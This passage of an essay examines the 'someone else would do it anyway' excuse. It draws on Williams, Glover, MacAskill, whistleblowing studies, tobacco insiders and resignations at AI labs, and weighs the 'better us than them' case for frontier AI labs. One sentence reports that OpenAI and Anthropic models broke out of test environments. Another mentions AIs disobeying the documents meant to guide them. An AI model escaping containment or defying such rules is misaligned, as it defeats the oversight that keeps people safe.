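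None of this helps when workers can't coordinate with their replacements. Engineers in one country may agree among themselves to refuse the work, but they can't make an agreement with a hostile government's engineers, whom they have never met. In that case, the excuse that someone else would do the work may be true whatever they do.

### Replaceable in doing good

Replaceability applies to good work as much as to harmful work. 80,000 Hours noticed people misusing the idea both to dismiss the harm of a job because someone else would do it and to turn down valuable work at charities for the same reason. Someone who works inside a company to reduce its harm, and says the company would carry on without him, has to consider whether it would also have hired someone else who would reduce harm.

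The relevant comparison is with the next most likely candidate for the job. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, defines replaceability by the difference it would make if that candidate held the position. On this view, William Farone's contribution at Philip Morris was whatever he achieved beyond what another chemist would have achieved in his place. That may have been little, since Helmut Wakeham had wanted a safer cigarette long before Farone arrived. Farone was probably much harder to replace as a witness, because few senior tobacco scientists were willing to explain to the government how cigarettes worked.

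The formula also gives a rough test for someone who does harmful work while trying to make it less harmful. If Marta leaves, total missile design falls by 0.2 of an engineer's work, so 80 percent of the harm from her post continues. If she stays, all of the work continues, but she may do it more carefully than her replacement would. Staying is better only if her care reduces the harm by more than 20 percent compared with her replacement. In general, the reduction has to exceed *d*/(*s* + *d*), which is smaller when she is easier to replace.

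In a contested industry, people with few objections are the most willing to apply for ordinary jobs, so a replacement could plausibly be indifferent to the harm. But a job meant to reduce harm probably attracts applicants who want to reduce it. A sustainability manager at an oil company or a safety researcher at a frontier lab should therefore expect the next candidate to have much the same motives, and would overestimate their own effect by imagining a replacement who doesn't care at all. To claim a large effect, they would need some other advantage over the next candidate, such as greater skill, more influence with the company's leaders, or more willingness to object when doing so is risky.

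## If someone else would do it, is it permissible to do it?

In most jobs, other people would do only part of the work that someone who quits leaves undone. But suppose the replacement excuse is completely true, so that if a chemist turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, an equally good chemist will take it and make the same weapons just as soon. The excuse then becomes a short argument:

- If the chemist refuses, the outcome will be just as bad.
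- An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
- So it is not wrong for the chemist to take the job.

In some cases, the facts are clear enough that we can't answer the argument by saying nobody can be sure what would happen. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, called a similar reply a "cop-out" for this reason. Anyone who thinks the chemist should refuse even in such a case has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

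### George and Jim

The best-known example of the problem is in Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a new chemistry PhD, can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist is not keen on them either, but he knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster.

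In a companion example, a botanist called Jim walks into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and would think both answers obvious. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he didn't think the answer in Jim's case was obvious.

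Williams objected to the idea that people are just as responsible for what they let others do as for what they do themselves. If Jim refuses, nineteen people he could have saved will die, and Williams accepted that Jim is in some sense responsible for that. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Pedro and the captain have plans of their own, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative."

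Williams's argument about integrity assumes that some commitments are so deep that a person's life is partly about them. George's opposition to chemical weapons may be one. A utilitarian has to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, and require George to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams thought this demand absurd and called it an attack on George's integrity. Utilitarians can agree that they demand this but deny that it is absurd. People sometimes should give up a deep commitment when keeping it would harm others too much, as Williams conceded that Jim probably should.

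He did not fully explain why the two cases differ. One possibility he raised is that the people Jim can save are real and standing in front of him, while those George might save are hypothetical or far away. Most people in contested industries are more like George. If Marta, the missile engineer, takes a job to keep out a more zealous rival, she can't name anyone she will save.

### Glover on making no difference

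Glover (1975), another British philosopher, took the excuse that someone else would do it more seriously because he agreed that only consequences decide whether an act is right. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, he discussed the British government's arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research. He pointed out that the excuse would defend almost anything, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

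Glover therefore questioned whether the outcome really would be just as bad. Even if another scientist did exactly the same research, other things would change:

- The scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other candidate might not have done.
- A refusal on principle can make weapons research less respectable among colleagues.
- Someone who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
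- A scientist who takes the job and secretly works as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day. The habit may spread to the rest of his life, or he may come to despise himself.

Some of these effects can grow, as when each person who sells a falling currency makes others more likely to sell. But Glover admitted that they don't always settle the matter. He imagined a scientist much like George, with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work. For him, the consequences might favour taking the job. Pomona College's ethics course notes, *Making No Difference* (2021), explain that in Glover's view an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

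Glover rejected a related excuse, that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who designs a small part of a missile can't treat her share as zero. But this doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would do it, because if another bandit would have taken the same beans, one bandit staying home would not have saved any.

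Glover was also suspicious of people who say that evil may come into the world, but not through them. When acting would have better consequences, he thought, such people keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable quality that had too much power over him. He would feel differently if Jim had read an article by Bernard Williams and decided to preserve his integrity when shooting would have saved nineteen lives.

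Williams replied that a person who helps someone is self-indulgent if he is thinking about his own generosity rather than what the other person needs. A utilitarian can make the same mistake by caring more about being a good utilitarian than about other people. He also denied that integrity is a motive. People with integrity act on what they care about most, and George may care about what nerve gas does to its victims, not about his own purity.

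This is a good answer to the charge of vanity, but if Jim refuses, the villagers die whatever his motive is. Williams himself had written that they are right to have no interest in Jim's integrity.

### MacAskill's case for taking the job

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that replaceability can make a job in a harmful industry the better choice. The paper is about which careers do the most good, not which ones morality requires. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away $100,000. If she turns down the charity, it will hire someone nearly as good, but whoever takes the higher-paying job in her place will probably donate very little.

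MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. Her donations could pay two workers at a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good she would have done in that job would have happened anyway (2 × 10 × 2 = 40).

Now suppose that Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer at a petrochemical company. MacAskill's argument for accepting runs as follows:

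- If Sophie refuses, another engineer will take the job and cause at least as much pollution.
- So nobody is worse off if she accepts, and the people her donations help are better off.
- The harm an industry does is a reason to refuse a job only if accepting it leaves somebody worse off.
- So Sophie has no such reason to refuse, and her donations give her a reason to accept.

He added that the world's poorest people would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation. He also cited Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept the factories less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

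Some critics doubt that Sophie's effect is so easy to calculate. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, objected that her replacement would leave another job for someone else to fill, so the comparison has to follow a whole chain of people. 80,000 Hours later suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. According to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a practical-ethics institute, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for harm they share with others. Someone in Sophie's position could easily exaggerate the case for accepting the job.

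MacAskill also acknowledged that Sophie might burn out, fail to get the job, or pick up her colleagues' values and stop donating. He suggested that a public or legally binding pledge would reduce the last risk. He was willing to grant that Williams was right about George, but he thought many graduates have no deep commitment against working for an oil company. And a campaigner who avoids oil companies only because they damage the climate has no reason to refuse the job if taking it would protect the climate more than refusing would.

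The argument's limits are harder to see. MacAskill did not want to defend what he called reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He thought a decent person could hardly do such work, that it would discredit earning money to give away, and that there were much stronger moral objections to it. But if another killer would have shot the same victim, a hit man who donates his fee leaves nobody worse off either. MacAskill's distinction between intended harm and side effects helps to defend Sophie, who doesn't want the pollution, more than Marta, whose missiles are supposed to kill people. Yet he counted arms work as merely controversial. To rule out the hit man on principle, we have to accept that a job can be wrong because of the harm it does, even when taking it leaves nobody worse off.

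### Complicity

Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. On some accounts, contributors are answerable for the wrong even if it would have happened without them. This view requires both that taking part in a wrong is itself something to answer for and that people can take part without changing the outcome. Glover would reject the first premise when taking part makes no difference at all.

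If the prison guard who strapped down a condemned man's left leg had refused, another guard would have done it. But if the execution was wrong, he still helped to carry it out. Or suppose a spare bandit is waiting outside Glover's village to replace anyone who drops out. Each bandit could then truthfully say the villagers would have gone hungry even if he had dropped out. Yet he ate someone's lunch, and most people would think he owes that villager a meal.

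A person can be answerable for an act even if it was permissible. If Jim shoots one villager to save nineteen, he owes the dead man's family an explanation, and he has a good one. So did Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort. Critics of MacAskill can therefore admire Schindler and still treat complicity as a reason against taking a job. On this view, someone who takes part in a wrong needs a positive reason, such as being able to save lives by doing so, and not just the fact that others were willing to do it.

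### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

People often answer the replacement excuse by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Glover thought this was little help. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must include every fact that affects the consequences. It then becomes, "What if every chemist took a weapons job that another chemist would otherwise take?", and the answer is the same as for one chemist. Ignoring what others will do can be dangerous, since a country might disarm because every country should, and its armed rivals might then destroy it.

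A more recent argument avoids part of this problem by asking how closely people's decisions are linked. It comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and applies to companies racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

- The companies reason in similar ways, so each one's choice is a good guide to what the others will choose.
- When choices are linked like this, each company should follow the policy that would be best if all of them followed it.
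- It would be best if they all stopped.
- So each company should stop.

Suppose two companies can each race or stop, and one of them values the outcome at 3 if both stop, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it stops alone. Whatever its rival does, it does better by racing. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the rival makes the same choice as it does. Stopping is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, so stopping is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. If *p* is 0.9, for instance, stopping is worth 2.7 and racing is worth 1.3.

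Many decision theorists reject this way of choosing because one company's decision doesn't cause its rival's. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI models, objected instead that not all the companies' choices are linked. Some companies in the race, and some that might join it, have expressed beliefs and intentions that suggest they would race even if everyone else agreed to stop, so Anthropic can't treat its own decision as a guide to theirs. If the rival in the example will race regardless, racing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0.

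Carlsmith's reply is convincing if such a rival is close behind. If it is years behind, the companies that do reason alike could still gain valuable time by stopping together. Companies' stated plans are also imperfect evidence, since a company may insist that it will race regardless only because it expects the others to race. Traders in the vaccine-market experiments similarly became too pessimistic about one another.

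### What a potential victim can ask

Some critics of AI companies argue that anyone whose life is at risk may ask each company to stop, whatever the others do. Their argument assumes that people have a right not to have their lives seriously endangered without their consent, and that a company must respect this right even if another is willing to violate it. For example, if several people are planning to murder Bob, none of them may try to kill him first by a method that is slightly less likely to work.

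Defenders of the companies argue that each company's duty depends on what the others will do. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent if a reckless company builds superintelligence first and 15 percent if a careful one does. Anyone choosing between the two would prefer the careful company, much as MacAskill thought the world's poorest people would want Sophie to take the petrochemical job.

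But someone can prefer a company that poses a 15 percent risk to one that poses a 30 percent risk without giving either permission to build, and can still ask both to stop. The villagers in Jim's case begged him to accept, and they were certain to die if he refused. People at risk from AI have given no such consent, and nobody knows that the reckless company would succeed or that the careful one would be safer. Those people would have less reason to ask a safety researcher to stop, unless the research also helped the company build dangerous systems sooner.

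## What distinguishes employees who refuse, resign or report?

Employees who object to their company's work can do more than keep quiet or leave. They have at least four options:

- Declining a task: staying in the job but refusing a particular piece of work. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and their managers postponed it.
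- Arguing inside: trying to change a decision through managers, memos or meetings, as Helmut Wakeham did at Philip Morris.
- Resigning: withdrawing one's labour, with or without saying why. Rotblat left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues his reason.
- Disclosing: telling outsiders what the company is doing, as William Farone did when he talked to the FDA.

Most research on the subject concerns whistleblowing, which covers disclosure and some arguing inside the organization. *On the Appropriateness of Research Design*, a review by Bjørkelo and Bye, gives the usual definition. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who reports illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them, including a manager in the same organization.

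The wrongdoing in these studies is mostly theft, bribery, fraud or harassment, which employers' rules forbid. A chemist who objects to cigarettes has no rule to cite and often no one to report to, so the findings may not apply fully to contested industries.

### What people expect to do and what they do

Most people think they would resist an unethical request. In 2012, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested whether students at a university in Amsterdam would. An experimenter told the students about a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that an earlier run had made people panic and hallucinate. He then asked them to write an enthusiastic message persuading other students to take part, without mentioning the risks. Forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee were within reach, along with a mailbox.

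Of the 149 participants, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 people, only 4 percent thought they would write the message. Few participants reported the study even though they risked very little by doing so, since nobody had a job to lose.

The three groups did not differ significantly in personality or personal background. But 9 percent of 149 is only about 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) did find a difference in a larger series of experiments with 600 students. Those who scored low on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure that includes deference to authority, were more likely to disobey.

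Whether people refuse also depends heavily on the task. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to a man whenever he failed at something. Only 30 percent followed the orders throughout. Participants could see the man's reaction, whereas the students who wrote the message would never see the people they were recruiting suffer. Like those students, most employees in contested industries don't see the suffering their work might cause.

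Studies of workplaces show a similar gap between intention and action. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. Personal and workplace characteristics were better predictors of whether people said they would report wrongdoing than of whether they had reported it. The average correlation between intending to report and reporting was just 0.05.

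That last figure comes from only two studies, and Bjørkelo and Bye think it is probably too low. In one of the two, fast-food workers said whether they would report a colleague who gave away French fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. Someone who had reported a theft and suffered for it might well have decided never to do so again. As of 2012, Bjørkelo and Bye could find no study that had measured people's intentions first and their behavior later.

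*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared hypothetical and real decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors mattered in both, but people underestimated how strongly fear of retaliation would affect them when the decision was real. An engineer who says she would quit if her company crossed some line is probably sincere, but she may underestimate how frightening quitting would be.

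### Character or circumstances?

There is some evidence that moral values influence who resists. In 2013, the psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who valued fairness more highly relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Participants assigned to write a short essay on the importance of fairness were also more willing to report than those assigned to write one on loyalty. This suggests that willingness to report doesn't depend only on fixed character.

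*Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report, with 289,458 participants. People with moral courage and a strong sense of right and wrong tended to be more willing to report. Morally disengaged people tended to be less willing, as Bandura would have predicted, but the review cites only one study for this. Demographic findings were contradictory. Five studies found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing.

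Relationships at work can matter as much as values. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they felt close to, and 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report a peer than a superior. These experiments also measured only intentions. But an employee who objects to her company's main product has to accuse both her friends and her bosses, so both effects would discourage her.

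Believing that a report will work seems to matter more than having a proactive personality. Bjørkelo and Bye cite a 2012 study that measured both among people who had seen wrongdoing. The odds ratio for reporting was 2.34 for perceived leverage over the situation and 1.43 for a proactive personality, where 1 would mean no relation. If a quarter of people at one level of perceived leverage reported what they saw, a ratio of 2.34 implies that about 44 percent would do so at the next level up. A ratio of 1.43 implies about 32 percent. But the researchers asked about leverage afterwards, and people whose reports succeeded may have remembered having more of it than they did.

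Evidence is mixed on whether employees with more formal power are more likely to report. Several studies found that managers, union representatives and long-serving staff report more often, but Oelrich found no effect of rank or tenure. Seniority may instead affect whether people speak up or resign. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a suggestion by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran that older, senior employees have the commitment and power to speak up where others would leave. A junior employee who thinks nobody will listen may see resigning as the only way to object.

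Researchers have paid less attention to savings and ties outside the industry, though both could easily determine whether someone is able to resist. Pay, health insurance and the right to live in a country can all depend on a job. Someone with a year's expenses saved and friends in other fields risks much less by refusing than an equally honest colleague with neither.

Self-interest can also encourage people to report, and a report made for personal gain can still be true and useful. By one estimate, close to half of whistleblowers may hope to gain personally. Reporting increases sharply when there is a reward.

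### Why colleagues resent people who refuse

Whistleblowers often suffer significant harm after they report, according to *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, a research review by Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025). Employers cause some of this harm, but colleagues can be hostile too.

In 2008, the psychologists Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez studied how people treat "moral rebels", who refuse on principle to do what everyone else is doing. In one experiment, participants worked on a task that had racist implications and then learned about someone who had refused to do it. Unlike observers who had not done the task, they disliked this person. They expected the rebel to look down on them, and this explained much of their dislike. The dislike disappeared if they had first described a quality or value important to them.

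These results suggest that people resent a rebel most when her refusal makes them doubt themselves. Staff who feel secure about their own morals might therefore treat dissenters better. But colleagues may also be angry for other reasons, such as having to do the rebel's work or thinking that she has misrepresented them to the press.

### Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist who had worked for health-care companies, became head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1989. He said he had hoped to develop a safer cigarette. By his account, lawyers removed sensitive material from the minutes of a scientific meeting, and managers refused to remove coumarin from a pipe tobacco because sales would suffer, although the flavouring had caused tumours in laboratory animals. He argued inside the company for four years but did not resign. Brown & Williamson fired him in March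 1993.

Wigand promised to keep the company's secrets in return for severance pay and medical cover, which he needed badly because one of his daughters had spina bifida. Later that year, the company sued him for allegedly breaking the agreement, and he signed a stricter one. In 1994 he nevertheless began secretly helping the FDA, and he also advised the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He recorded an interview in 1995 and testified that November in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. CBS held the interview back for months because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue, and broadcast it in February 1996.

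By then he was teaching in a high school for about a tenth of his old salary, and his marriage was breaking up. Investigators working for the company compiled a 500-page dossier to discredit him. The Wall Street Journal checked it and found little support for many of its most serious accusations.

Wigand was brave, but his circumstances had also changed. When he went to the FDA, he no longer had a career at Brown & Williamson to protect, though he still had a lot to lose. He also had somewhere to take his evidence, because the FDA was investigating nicotine and states were suing the industry. A lawyer for Mississippi represented him for free. A paralegal had secretly copied thousands of the company's documents, which became public in 1994 and 1995 and supported much of what Wigand said. A Brown & Williamson chemist who knew the same things in 1975 would have had no such investigation to help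 and no public documents to support his account.

Wigand, Farone and DeNoble all spoke publicly after their companies had forced them out. Dismissal left them with less to lose by speaking, and it gave them a grievance, which the companies' lawyers were quick to point out. We can therefore learn little from the best-known tobacco insiders about what leads someone to give up a job voluntarily.

The famous cases are also misleading because resisters who prove right are more likely to be remembered. People remember Wigand because courts and documents later supported him. Suppose 100 employees in various industries warn of a disaster and ten turn out to be right. Those ten may get films and biographies, while the public forgets the other 90, who perhaps ruined their careers over a harmless product. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that resisters are nearly always right,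 although 90 of these 100 were wrong. Employees deciding whether to resist don't yet know which group they will be in.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

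The protesters had several advantages. Skilled AI engineers were scarce, so Google needed them and they could find other jobs. They also acted in large numbers, which made it hard to punish individuals. Their request was modest because Maven was a small part of Google's business.

Employee opposition led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, but the military continued the programme with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. So the excuse that someone else would do the work was at least partly true. Outsiders can't easily establish whether Google's withdrawal slowed the programme or made it worse. The change at Google did not last. The company fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

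The same issue returned in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's pressure. They were trying to make the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway false, since Anthropic's refusal would matter much more if its rivals refused too.

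### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he was objecting to OpenAI rather than to building advanced AI.

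Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought it would cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

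The agreements make earlier quiet departures hard to interpret. Someone who signed and left without comment may have had no complaint, or may have had a serious one but been unable to afford to voice it. In June, a group made up mostly of former OpenAI employees published an open letter calling for stronger protection for people who raise concerns. They said AI companies had retaliated against staff who spoke out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

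### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development deliberately. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

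Signing was much safer than what Wigand or Kokotajlo did. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so employees were often agreeing with their own bosses. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

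The letter may still have been useful because it showed employees what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Without a public list of names, employees might have underestimated one another's scruples, like the traders in the vaccine-market experiments and many of Gusterson's weapons scientists. But the list does not show how many signers would refuse to work if their companies failed to coordinate.

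The signers also accepted the main premise of the replacement excuse, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An employee could therefore sign in good faith and continue making models more capable.

### Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not mainly a safety researcher. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He thought that OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic staff had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

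*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. He was asking them to stop using this replacement excuse. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with some of what he said about the danger.

He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, since he could have waited two months and then said the same thing. His OpenAI shares may have made the loss easier to afford. His short time at Anthropic also fits the idea that newcomers tend to leave in situations where senior people would argue.

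Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but unlike Wigand, who revealed facts that his former employer denied, he warned about a danger that the companies' own leaders had already acknowledged. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments. So his evidence was mostly public, and the new information was that someone who had worked at both companies found it alarming enough to quit.

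That can still influence people. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he did not explain what anyone should do about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. But Anthropic can presumably hire another researcher to train its models, so his leaving may have little direct effect. His influence will depend mostly on whether other employees or governments act on what he said. Nobody can yet say whether he will turn out to be right, as some other resisters did.

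### What staying does and doesn't show

Staying does not prove that Coxon's former colleagues are making excuses, though they may be. A researcher may think the danger is smaller than Coxon believes, or agree with him about the danger but expect to reduce it more by staying. She may need the salary or a work visa. Moral disengagement involves setting aside a moral standard, which none of these reasons requires. Someone who stays out of fear may also know that the work is wrong.

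Outsiders also see only some of the four acts. A resignation post can reach millions, while a researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous feature, or persuades a manager to delay a release, may be barred by confidentiality from saying so. Wigand argued inside Brown & Williamson for four years, but outsiders didn't know this until he had left, and before then he would have looked to them like any other well-paid tobacco executive.

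People sometimes resign because they are tired, have quarrelled with a manager or have a better offer, and may later describe the decision as a moral one. A resignation therefore doesn't prove a clear conscience. To learn whether someone who stayed was morally disengaged, it would help to know what she refused to do, what objections she raised, and whether she ever decided what would make her leave. Rotblat could recognize when to leave because he had been clear about why he joined.

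## How closely does "better us than them" at AI labs follow these patterns?

Some AI safety staff have been as clear as Rotblat about why they joined. Their usual reason is the "better us than them" argument, which has four premises:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
- How dangerous it turns out to be depends partly on who builds it.
- A careful lab can influence the outcome only if its own models are among the most capable.
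- The good that such a lab does outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.

The first premise is the replacement excuse, which on its own would justify a reckless lab equally well. The other three are meant to show that a careful lab makes things better. Someone deciding whether to work there also has to believe that she would do more good than whoever would be hired instead, and more than she could do elsewhere.

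Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for the third premise. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how problems change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only someone with access to them can prove it. These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the most capable models, but access doesn't always require building them, because governments could make companies open their models to outside researchers.

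The fourth premise depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless lab builds superintelligence first and 15 percent if a careful one does. If a careful lab enters the race and has a 40 percent chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 24 percent (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 30). But its entry may make every lab hurry. If the haste raises both risks by a quarter, the overall risk is back at 30 percent, and any larger increase means the careful lab's entry has made things worse.

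Anthropic acknowledged this problem and called its response a balancing act. It also described its plans for three scenarios. If safety was easy, it would help bring about AI's benefits sooner. If safety was hard but possible, it would look for methods that worked. If safety was impossible, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could stop AI development. Each plan is sensible, but together they give Anthropic a reason to exist however hard safety turns out to be. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, the software designer Andy Matuschak objected that it never discussed incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all have strong ones to speed up.

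### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

The argument predates the labs that now use it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, in 2014. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to notes on the magazine article *Can Humanity Survive AI*. Musk, who feared extinction, thought Page was far too relaxed about it. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015.

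Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed, so he can't have invented it to excuse work he was already doing there. But this doesn't show that it was his real motive, because an ambitious person can find a worthy reason for a venture before starting it, much as Sykes and Matza thought delinquents could prepare their excuses in advance.

The founders soon applied the second premise to one another. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to Musk's demand for control of the company. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and political power, quotes their fear that he could use superhuman AI to become a dictator "if he chose to". Musk left the following year.

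In 2021, seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. They had left because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety, according to a profile on the investment site inter.capital. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models, so they had helped build the lead of the company they now distrusted.

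Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each new founder could repeat Altman's reasoning with a different name in place of Google. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, so no newcomer has removed the developer it distrusted. This matters for the fourth premise, because a founder has to count both the speed her own lab adds and the rivals others may found in response.

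### Carlsmith's case for joining

Before he moved to Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. His post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), may be the most detailed defence by anyone who has taken such a job. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in this. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thought the only viable justification for taking the risk was that someone else might build it anyway, and that the medical and economic benefits were not enough.

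He nevertheless guessed that Anthropic did more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for other companies and support regulation. When he imagined the industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about it. He admitted that this thought experiment could mislead, because it also has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would severely damage its business.

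Carlsmith did not think the company's overall effect settled whether he should work there. He reasoned that a new employee, by default, strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so people who join a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular person's work can counteract that harm, as William Farone hoped his would at Philip Morris.

Anthropic had hired him to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He also described an objection to this work, that most of the risk of extinction may come from AIs that disobey such documents. He gave the objection some weight but thought the work was worth trying.

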